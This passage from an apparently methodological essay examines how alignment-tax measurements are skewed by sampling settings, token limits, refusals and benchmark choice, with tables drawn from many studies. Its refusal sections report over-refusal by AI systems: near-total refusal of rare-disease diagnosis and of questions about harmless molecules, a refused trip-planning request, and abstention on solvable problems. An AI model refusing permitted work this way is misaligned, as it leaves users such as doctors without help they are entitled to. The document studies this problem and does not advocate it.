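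Chen Yang also looked at where the losses come from. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the trained model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the test, 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve collapsed like the second, and they account for the whole deficit at large k. On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished and boxed an answer, usually the same wrong one. It still failed most of them when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. This is good evidence of a real but small loss, since neither the answer format nor the length limit can explain it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise predicts that losses at large k will concentrate on problems where the base model's success rate is low but not negligible.

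Results also vary with the task. Cheng and colleagues usually found lower pass@1024 after RL in mathematics. But RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool and questions that need two searches, the second based on the results of the first. With 64 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and its starting model solved 77. A version trained to imitate expert examples of the same training problems solved 73. The four-question gain from RL is small, but it is evidence against the idea that RL always narrows what a model can do.

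All these comparisons concern RL on tasks with checkable answers. They don't establish that preference or safety training has the same effect, although the diversity losses in Olmo 3 make that plausible.

### Twenty attempts against one

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, by Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, contains some of the largest apparent losses from post-training in the literature. It compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions at pass@20. These are the GSM8K results for the five largest pairs:

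| Model | Base, no examples | Instruct, no examples | Gap | Gap with eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.65 | 67.93 | 29.72 | −3.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 30.70 | −1.21 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 32.67 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 26.69 | 1.29 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 31.23 | 2.05 |

Something other than arithmetic ability must be lowering the large models' scores. In the same experiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored 84.84%, 17 points more than the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2. This makes it very hard to believe that the fourth column measures an alignment tax, which would mean that instruction tuning destroyed about a third of the large models' ability to do grade-school arithmetic.

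Munjal and colleagues nominally gave base and instruction-tuned models 20 attempts each, but generated them differently. For base models they used CoT decoding, which starts a separate attempt from each of the 20 most probable first tokens and then always picks the most probable next token, so every attempt begins differently. For instruction-tuned models they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05.

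Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.05 the power is 20. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, it picks the second only about once in 3,300 times, compared with about one time in three at the more usual 0.6. Twenty samples at 0.05 will therefore be nearly identical on most questions, and pass@20 will be close to pass@1. The base models got 20 attempts, while the instruction-tuned models in effect got little more than one. On the same test, the base version of Olmo 3 scored 56% with one attempt and at least 94% with 16.

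The answer formats also differed. Base models could write freely, and a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, then searched the text for the first final answer. Instruction-tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into separate fields of a JSON object, and software repaired minor errors. The earlier results on strict formats showed that such a requirement alone can substantially lower some models' scores.

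Dividing the 32.67 points exactly between these causes would require rerunning the models, but the last column strongly suggests that most of the gap came from how the instruction-tuned Llama presented its answer or approached the task, not from the number of attempts. Eight solved examples raised its score from 58.15% to 91.51%. If the sampling settings stayed the same, which the paper gives no reason to doubt, the model scored over 91% with what was effectively little more than one attempt. The remaining 3.86-point gap isn't clear evidence of a tax either, because the base model still had far more varied attempts.

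On Math-500, the paper itself shows how much depends on the grading program:

| Model | Base minus instruct, standard grader | Base minus instruct, Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | −7.2 | −3.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Two apparent losses of more than 10 points nearly disappear. Kimi-K2's gap changes sign, though 0.4 points is only two questions out of 500. The paper also reports that scores fall steeply when the problems are altered so that memorized solution methods no longer work. The instruction-tuned Kimi-K2, for example, falls from 94.2% to 76.3%. The paper gives no scores for the base models on the altered problems, so these falls can't show that instruction tuning made the models more brittle.

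The results on MedCalc, a benchmark of clinical calculations, have a more basic problem, most likely a copying error. In the test without examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores to two decimal places in six of seven categories, and overall scores of 61.89% and 62.08%. These two rows also produce the largest gaps in the table, 22.6 and 33.1 points. With one solved example, both models' scores fall by about 16 points, while the other six base models all improve. If scores were copied by mistake, at least one of the two gaps is meaningless. Other base rows repeat too. Qwen3-8B's scores without examples are also listed as Qwen3-0.6B's scores with one example, and all eight base rows are the same whether the test asks for a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning.

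Munjal and colleagues state that they left identical sampling for instruction-tuned models to future work. They wanted to see whether the usual advantage of instruction tuning survives when base models get a stronger sampling method, and their design is reasonable for that question. The result is useful because it shows that the larger base models can solve more than 90% of GSM8K questions within 20 varied attempts, so they had much of the ability before instruction tuning. The study also supports the finding that instruction-tuned models can depend heavily on solved examples, at least when they must answer in JSON. It doesn't support the abstract's stronger suggestion that these models rely on prompting patterns instead of reasoning, and the gaps it reports between base and instruction-tuned models don't estimate an alignment tax.

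### Answers that run out of room

Every test also caps the number of tokens in an answer. If a model reaches the limit before it states a final answer, the scoring program marks the response wrong, however good the reasoning was. The limit penalizes whichever model writes more, and post-training can make answers longer or shorter.

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of an RL model's gain comes from finishing in time. The study covers 20 released models and the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, with eight answers per problem. Those starting models had already learned to reason at length, so they are not base models in the strict sense. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

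- **Finishing**: the model completes its answer within the limit more often.
- **Reliability**: the answers it completes are correct more often.
- **Reach**: the model solves problems on which its starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same count in the other direction.

Leaving reach aside, the score is the share of answers finished multiplied by the accuracy of the finished ones, so the calculation is

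finishing part = (change in share finished) × (trained model's accuracy when finished)

reliability part = (starting model's share finished) × (change in accuracy when finished)

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 48%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 82% of those right, for a score of 73.8%. Of the 25.8-point gain, 24.6 points (30 × 0.82) come from finishing more answers and 1.2 points (0.6 × 2) come from getting more of the finished answers right. A reader who saw only the two scores would think the model had become far better at solving problems.

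This is roughly what happened at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where changes in whether models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in score, counting both gains and losses. The starting models could solve many of the problems when given more tokens. On physics and mathematics problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and their starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

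When the starting model had enough room to finish its answers, the gain came mostly from reliability. Sixteen of the models were trained with length limits that already let their starting models finish at least 93% of their physics answers. For these sixteen, reliability added 3.2 points on average, and finishing more answers added 0.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Shan Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just five held up after more sampling or a reading of the answers.

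The strict definition of reach keeps the figure low. If the starting model never gets a problem right but leaves even one attempt unfinished, the trained model's success counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for models with generous length limits and a third for those with tight ones. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that the RL-trained models had solved. Counting them as new reach would raise the figure above 2 points only for ProRL v2, to 6.7.

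A length limit can make a capability loss appear where there is none, and it can also inflate a gain. RL made Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B write longer answers, and the share it finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Chen Yang found that changing the limit reversed the result on programming problems. Two RL models beat their starting model at k = 1 with 8,000 tokens, but did significantly worse at every k up to 64 with 2,000, because the lower limit cut off 61% to 82% of their answers, compared with 50% of the starting model's.

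Limits also change where pass@k curves cross. Chen Yang ran DeepScaleR and its starting model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits:

| Token limit | Cut off, starting model | Cut off, RL model | Does the starting model overtake by k = 64? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | no |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | yes, but the evidence is weak |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | yes, with statistical support |

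The tight limit hid the loss here by lowering the starting model's score. True base models can be affected more, because they haven't been trained to end their answers. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, so part of its 26-point gain from RL at k = 1 may come only from learning when to stop.

Shan Yang recommends reporting the share of finished answers next to every score and testing at or above the length limit used in the model's training. Three of the 20 models scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the higher limits used in their training. One of the three, QuestA, still lost 7 points on MATH-500 at its own limit, so that loss is more likely to be real. A tester who can't allow longer answers can still calculate bounds. In the example above, the starting model got 48% right and left 40% unfinished,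 so its score with no length limit would be between 48% and 88%.

### Matching the budget

Tu and colleagues argue that many reported gains from RL come partly from extra search. They criticize comparisons that report pass@k for the trained model but give the base model only one or five attempts. They ask researchers to use the same k for both models, disclose all sampling settings, and plot the score against k in a saturation curve. They also ask for at least three runs with different random seeds, because chance can move scores on small tests by several points.

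Similar labels make it easy to miss that two scores measure different things. A score marked "avg@64" is the average accuracy of 64 single attempts, so it estimates pass@1 with less noise. "Maj@64" grades only the most common of 64 answers. Pass@64 gives credit if any of the 64 is right. For a model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time and otherwise keeps giving the same wrong answer, avg@64 is about 10%, maj@64 is practically zero and pass@64 is 99.9%.

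A fair comparison needs the same sampling procedure as well as the same k, as the GSM8K comparison with 20 attempts on each side showed. Even then, a shared temperature may suit one model better. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, ran every Olmo 3 version at 0.6, although Olmo 3's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Repeating the comparison at two or three temperatures shows how much this matters.

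Two models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of computation. If an aligned model reasons for 8,000 tokens and a base model answers in 400, one attempt each gives the aligned model 20 times as much text to work with. Allowing the base model 20 attempts equalizes the tokens, but then someone has to pick out the correct answer. Unit tests can do that for a program, but a person who asks a chat model a medical question usually has no way to do it. Pass@1 is therefore normally the right measure of performance as deployed. Showing that alignment erased an ability requires a large k for both models, a length limit that nearly all answers fit within, and a reading of the rare successes to rule out luck.

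## Refusals and other outputs that are not attempts to answer

Some outputs that score zero are not attempts to answer the question. An aligned model may refuse, say that it doesn't know, or hedge without committing to an answer. A base model may continue the prompt with other plausible text, such as another question. Most scoring programs count all of these as wrong answers, which makes the alignment tax look larger when they come from the aligned model and smaller when they come from the base model.

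### Is a base model's wrong answer a failed attempt?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, argue that a tester often can't tell whether a base model's output is an attempt to answer the question, because the most plausible continuation of a text isn't always a correct one. For example, a textbook may print a question, give a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern can follow "Answer:" with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A program that extracts only the "C" records a reasoning error. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a public pretraining dataset, including one about a common mistake with supply and demand.

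Chan and colleagues also gave 13 base models thousands of short arguments in two forms. An example of the first is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where the valid conclusion is that Sam made dinner. In the second form, the middle sentence is "Sam made dinner", which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both forms with whichever half of the opening sentence had not yet been repeated, which gives a valid conclusion in the first form and a fallacy in the second. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models follow a verbal pattern whether or not the conclusion is valid. The result fits that explanation, but a model that reasoned and made a common human mistake would write the same thing. The prompts also contained no instructions or solved examples.

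A good few-shot prompt addresses much of their argument. After eight questions, each followed by its correct answer, the most plausible text after a ninth question is its correct answer, so predicting the text and answering the question become nearly the same task. Chan and colleagues accept that examples could work this way in theory, but object that in practice a model may copy only surface features, such as the answer format or how often each answer letter was correct.

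The reply holds well on whether the base model attempts the question, which testers can check by reading its outputs, but is weaker on whether the attempt is the model's best. A prompt with eight correct answers could be a teacher's answer key or a good student's homework, and a model that continues it as homework will sometimes write a mistake it could have avoided. Even a well-prompted base model may therefore score below its ability. Chan and colleagues advise researchers to study reasoning in instruction-tuned models instead, but estimating an alignment tax requires a score for the base model.

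### Attempt rate and accuracy when attempting

Non-attempts enter a score in the same way as answers that an extractor misses:

accuracy = attempt rate × accuracy when attempting

Suppose a base model attempts all 1,000 questions on a test and gets 700 right, or 70%. The aligned model attempts 900 and gets 74% of those right, which is 666 correct answers, or 66.6% of all the questions. The aligned model scores 3.4 points lower on overall accuracy but 4 points higher on accuracy for attempted questions.

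Neither number measures the change in ability. The 3.4-point loss would be right only if the aligned model would have got all 100 refused questions wrong. The 4-point gain comes from comparing the models on different sets of questions, and refused questions are not a random sample. If they were hard and the base model got only 30 of them right, it got 670 of the other 900 right, or 74.4%, and the aligned model is 0.4 points behind on the questions both models attempted. If they were easy and the base model got 90 right, it scored 67.8% on the other 900, and the aligned model is 6.2 points ahead.

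A tester with both models' answers can always make this matched comparison, but it leaves open what the aligned model could have done with the 100 questions it refused. It might have got none of them right or all of them, so its score with every question attempted lies between 66.6% and 76.6%. The true change is somewhere between a loss of 3.4 points and a gain of 6.6. If both models leave questions unattempted, the bounds on the loss are

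smallest loss = base score − aligned score − aligned model's non-attempt rate

largest loss = base score − aligned score + base model's non-attempt rate

### Refusals on biology, chemistry and security questions

Refusals now affect some ordinary capability benchmarks enough to reverse their results. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested a model that Anthropic released in June 2026 against two earlier Claude models and GPT-5. The earlier models and GPT-5 refused almost nothing on these three text benchmarks. The figures are percentages, and the upper bound assumes that Fable 5 would have got every refused question right:

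| Benchmark | Refused by Fable 5 | Score, refusals wrong | Score, answered questions only | Upper bound | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 96.0 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0 | 65.0 | 81.3 | 85.0 | 76.6 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 12.4 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model once refusals are left out. The MedXpertQA results support this, because Fable 5 leads even with every refusal counted as wrong. The MedQA results are inconclusive, because Fable 5's 96.6% accuracy covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while the other models' scores cover all 1,273. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Fable 5 got only 36 of those wrong, so the other models must all have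 correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 it refused. Given these counts, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy on the questions that Fable 5 answered could be anywhere from 93.9% to 98.0%, which could be higher or lower than Fable 5's.

The refusals also varied by subject. Questions from the basic-science stage of the licensing exam made up 92% of the refused MedQA questions but 45% of the answered ones. On RareBench, where a model lists likely diagnoses for a patient with a rare disease, Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases.

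These refusals are probably weak evidence about the model's weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, plus classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests on certain subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In 39 of the 305 refused MedXpertQA cases, the returned text included substantial clinical reasoning, so the model was attempting the question when something stopped it.

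On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 55.56% in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI when refusals counted as failures. The two versions have the same weights, so nearly all of that 38-point gap must come from the classifiers. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

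Testers can also send refused questions to a second, fallback model. With Opus 4.8 answering them, Fable 5's GPQA score rose to 93.18%. This is close to Mythos 5's score, but it measures a mixture of two models. Such a score can be far from either model's ability, as Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows for a later version. On SRE Bench, a test of computer operations work, fallback models took part in 195 of 262 tasks. The combined score was 22.9%, or 10.7% with those tasks counted as failures. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 42%. Counting the other 195 as all failed or all solved gives bounds of 11% and 85%, which are too far apart to give a useful estimate of its ability.

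Such scores also go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks, so a score measured in June can understate what users got from the same weights in September.

Refusal rates differ widely between models and tasks. In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of prompts about harmless molecules, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 refused in more than half of its attempts at a DNA design task that Claude Sonnet 4 never refused. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. On the riskiest prompts, half of the 18 frontier models sometimes hedged but still gave partial help. These replies fit neither category when a program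 sorts replies into refusals and answers.

Training can also change refusal rates without any classifier, even when it has nothing to do with safety. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counts refusals before and after fine-tuning for tone. On 14,000 MedQA prompts, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 633 times before the fine-tuning, 50 times after training for warmth and 710 times after training for coldness. The researchers removed refusals before calculating accuracy, so they don't count as errors, but each version is scored on a slightly different set of questions.

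### Base models that refuse

Base models also refuse some requests, so not every refusal by an aligned model can be attributed to post-training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave three base models 100 harmful requests in a chat-like layout. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

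LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the harmful requests, so ChatGPT text leaking into the pretraining data can't explain all refusals by base models. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the moralizing ones of its chat version. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers adds that Pythia, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of the requests, and 100% when a system prompt introduced a helpful assistant. The prompt's layout therefore strongly affects how often a base model refuses. A few-shot prompt of exam questions resembles a chat much less, so base models probably rarely refuse on ordinary benchmarks.

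Developers can also teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines, then including them in the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that SafeLM, a safety-pretrained model, refused to plan a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because the style was "not appropriate". If a base model has had this kind of training, its score already reflects some of the capability loss from alignment, so the difference between its score and the aligned model's will understate that loss.

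### When training turns "I don't know" into an answer

Post-training can also raise the attempt rate. Tu and colleagues call this attempt inflation and argue that RL on checkable tasks turns abstentions into confident answers. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. If a model that abstained on 200 of 1,000 four-option questions learns to guess at random on them, it gains about 50 correct answers. Its score rises by 5 points without any new knowledge, which is enough to hide a 5-point alignment tax.

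Tu and colleagues compared how many factual questions each model left unanswered and how accurate the models were on questions that all the models in a group attempted:

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| The same size, fine-tuned on reasoning examples | 76 | 17.5% |
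| The same size, RL | 63 | 17.1% |

Attempts rose sharply in both groups, but the Qwen rows don't show that RL was the cause. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples removed nearly all the abstentions by itself, and accuracy on shared questions barely changed. DeepSeek-R1 was also more accurate on shared questions, so its improvement can't come only from attempting more questions.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide more direct evidence. They altered mathematics problems so that they had no answer, for example by deleting a necessary number, and tested four models before and after RL. The training cut refusal rates, in some cases by 80% or more, and afterwards no model declined more than 2% of the altered problems. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct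 declined 90% of unanswerable problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 72%, the same as after ordinary RL, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% rather than 90%. Some of that 5-point difference may come from solvable problems that the model now declines.

How often a model abstains depends heavily on the reward used in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the reward for "I don't know" when training a small Granite model on medical questions. The model never abstained at one setting and got 49.1% right, but at another it abstained every time and got 0%. The 0% score is not evidence that the model lost medical knowledge, because it didn't try to answer any of the questions.

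A model may also abstain on questions it can answer. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model trained with a heavy penalty for wrong answers abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before the training. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false logic questions. Three models then chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. An unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect.

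When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and asked the abstained questions again, the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the models could answer these questions. But guessing alone would give 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%, so many of the abstentions may have been justified. An estimate of capability loss would be too high if it counted all the abstentions as errors, and too low if it counted them all as questions the model could answer.

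### When a refusal counts as part of the tax

For performance as deployed, a refusal of a legitimate question is a loss. A doctor who asks for likely diagnoses and gets a refusal isn't helped, even if the model could have answered. Refusing a dangerous request isn't a loss, because safety measures are meant to prevent such answers. For example, one *ABC-Bench* task is a disguised request for a way past the screening of DNA orders. Counting refusals of that task as lost usefulness would penalize a model for working as intended. If a separate classifier blocks a legitimate question, the product is less useful, but alignment training hasn't made the model less capable.

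When the goal is to measure underlying ability, a refusal is missing data, and the tester has to get an answer another way. Rewording the prompt may not be enough. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from their RareBench prompt and reran the 1,115 refused cases, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It named the right disease first in 39% of the 104 it now answered, but these weren't a random sample, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for the rest. If the refusal comes from the model's weights, a tester can score the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of a written reply. If it comes from a classifier, the tester needs access to the model without the classifier.

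If the tester in the 1,000-question example gets answers to the 100 refused questions in one of these ways, and 60 are right, the aligned model's ability is 72.6%, which is 2.6 points above the base model. Its users still get correct answers to 66.6% of the questions, which is 3.4 points below the base model.

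## Which benchmarks are chosen

A tester who has dealt with prompts, extraction, sampling and refusals still has to decide which abilities to test. That choice alone can determine whether post-training appears to help or harm.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reports opposite results for the same models on different kinds of benchmark. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks where the model has to learn something new from the solved examples. In one task, the model sees a person's answers to several survey questions and has to predict the next answer. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary capability tests, it significantly raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The study used the best of three prompt formats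 for each instruction-tuned model, so an unfamiliar prompt probably doesn't explain the losses.

Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. Tests of text prediction usually favor the base model, because pretraining optimizes text prediction. When Sorensen and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to free-text answers, instruction tuning made the result worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2. In all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, it also worsened calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. The loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 measurements fits the same pattern. Which model does better can change even within one kind of task. Shapira and colleagues found that base models were better at predicting repeated games and aligned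 models were better at predicting one-shot games.

The scoring measure matters too. On one survey dataset, instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. But its average loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability of the real answer fell from 22% to under 2%. The tuned model is nearly as good at giving a single best guess, but much worse at simulating a population of survey respondents.

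### One training procedure, three different losses

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) found losses from half a point to 30 points in the same training runs. Yuan first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 862 synthetic examples about US company filings, including prose answers, tool calls and routing labels. Yuan then trained it on 549 pairs of replies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. In 378 pairs, the preferred reply was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shorter version without the numbers and dates. In the other 171, the rejected reply called the wrong tool. An extra term in the training objective kept the preferred replies probable. Both stages adjusted the same added weights, equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters.

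Yuan ran the DPO stage with eight random seeds and tested each resulting model on three tasks of 160 questions. In the extraction task, the model has to give a company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and its date. In the JSON task, it has to write a tool call. In the routing task, it has to classify the user's query with one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

| Task | Accuracy before DPO | Mean accuracy after | Change in points | Range over eight seeds |
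|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −3.75 to +2.50 |
| JSON tool call | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −6.25 to −1.88 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −45.00 to −16.87 |

Yuan set a tolerance of 5 points in advance and used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a larger change. Extraction passed. JSON narrowly failed because one of its confidence intervals reached −5.31, and routing failed by a wide margin. The average loss over the three tasks, 11.4 points, does not represent the loss on any one of them.

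Yuan infers that the damage may depend on how much a task's format resembles the preferred replies. Routing suffered most, and its bare labels look very different from a 200-word analysis. But Yuan did not measure similarity and does not claim to have found the cause. The pattern is also imperfect, since JSON lost more than extraction even though the preference data included tool calls and nothing like the extraction task. Familiar content may have protected extraction, because at least half of its questions shared a company and section with filings used for the preference data.

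The earlier fine-tuning suggests another explanation. It taught routing labels and tool calls, but nothing in the extraction format. DPO then adjusted the same weights on data that included tool calls but not routing. The model had therefore newly learned both routing and JSON, but DPO gave it some practice only at JSON, and it had less to forget about extraction. This predicts the same order of losses. Repeating the DPO stage with some routing examples mixed in would help to separate the two explanations.

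The experiment is good evidence that one procedure can leave one ability intact and badly damage another, since routing was the worst task with every seed. We can infer little from it about the usual size of an alignment tax, because it used one small model, synthetic preferences and no safety training, and the largest loss was in a narrow skill that the model had just learned from a few hundred examples.

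### When a format failure is a real loss

A difference between two models' benchmark scores reflects a difference in ability only if nothing else that affects the scores has changed. *DACE* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, assumes this when it argues that on its version of ARC-Challenge, which has no solved examples and a controlled format, "any regression primarily reflects loss of core reasoning". Those controls remove one alternative explanation, but a model can still lose points by refusing to answer or by putting its answer where the extractor misses it. *DACE* also treats MMLU as a test of both world knowledge and learning from examples, so a drop on MMLU alone can't show which of the two has declined.

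Yuan's tasks show why format failures need different treatment in different tests. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% with exact-match scoring, but 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" were counted as the same section. The model was still finding the right section, so the apparent collapse was a scoring error.

In routing, the format is part of the skill because software uses the label to pass the query to the matching component. An invented label such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2 should therefore count as a failure, even if the model understood the question perfectly. After DPO, 10.6% of routing answers had no valid label and 25.8% had a valid but wrong one. Before DPO, all errors together made up 6.25% of answers, so valid but wrong labels rose by at least 19.5 points. Most of the routing loss would therefore remain even if a tester didn't count invalid labels as errors.

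### What recent papers test

Papers that check whether alignment harms capability use different tests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) study models that reason at length and test them mostly on mathematics or programming. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses two tests of knowledge and science and one of mathematics. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) uses older tests of knowledge and common sense. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* both include tests of instruction following.

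| Paper | Knowledge and science | Mathematics | Code | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Tax* | GPQA | AIME 2024, MATH-500 | | |
| *PolicyAlign* | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | | |
| *SAVeR²* | MMLU | AIME 2024, MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval | |
| *Addition by Subtraction* | MMLU, ARC-Challenge | | | TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag |
| *Preference Data Selection* | MMLU, ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval |
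| *Automated Researchers* | MMLU | GSM8K | | IFEval |

No test appears in all six suites, and none of the suites covers calibration, diversity or translation. Early studies did test translation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. InstructGPT's most persistent losses were also in reading and translation. So a newer paper that reports no tax on mathematics and code doesn't show that these losses have gone away.

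Even within one suite, the measured capability loss from a method can vary widely between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on two kinds of safety data: direct refusals after a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. Direct refusals lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 42.8 points and SafeChain lowered it by 4.2, a ratio of about ten to one. On AIME 2024, the losses were 26.7 and 10.0 points, a ratio of less than three to one.

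### How one test moves an average

Suppose alignment changes a model's scores on five tests by +1, −1, 0, −1 and +11 points, an average gain of 2 points. If the tester replaces the last test with one on which the model loses 4 points, the average becomes a loss of 1 point, though the model is the same. Replacing one of five tests moves the average by a fifth of the difference between the two tests' score changes.

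The results in *Addition by Subtraction* work much like this. Its safety method raised scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, by 9 to 14 points. Truthfulness is closer to an aim of alignment than to a general capability. The paper lists every test separately, so a reader can work out the average change with and without it:

| Model | All five tests | Without TruthfulQA |
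|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +2.1 | −0.3 |

Weighting benchmarks equally can also give a few questions a lot of influence. Sun and colleagues report that SAVeR² raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average from 73.35 to 73.84. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 66.67% to 70.00%, which is one more correct answer out of 30. Without AIME, the average falls by 0.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell by only 0.7 points, although its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 6.0.

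Averages can also count one ability twice. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied a public leaderboard that averages six tests for 4,576 models. They calculated its effective dimensionality, a rough upper limit on how many independent things the tests measure:

ED = 1 / Σ λᵢ²

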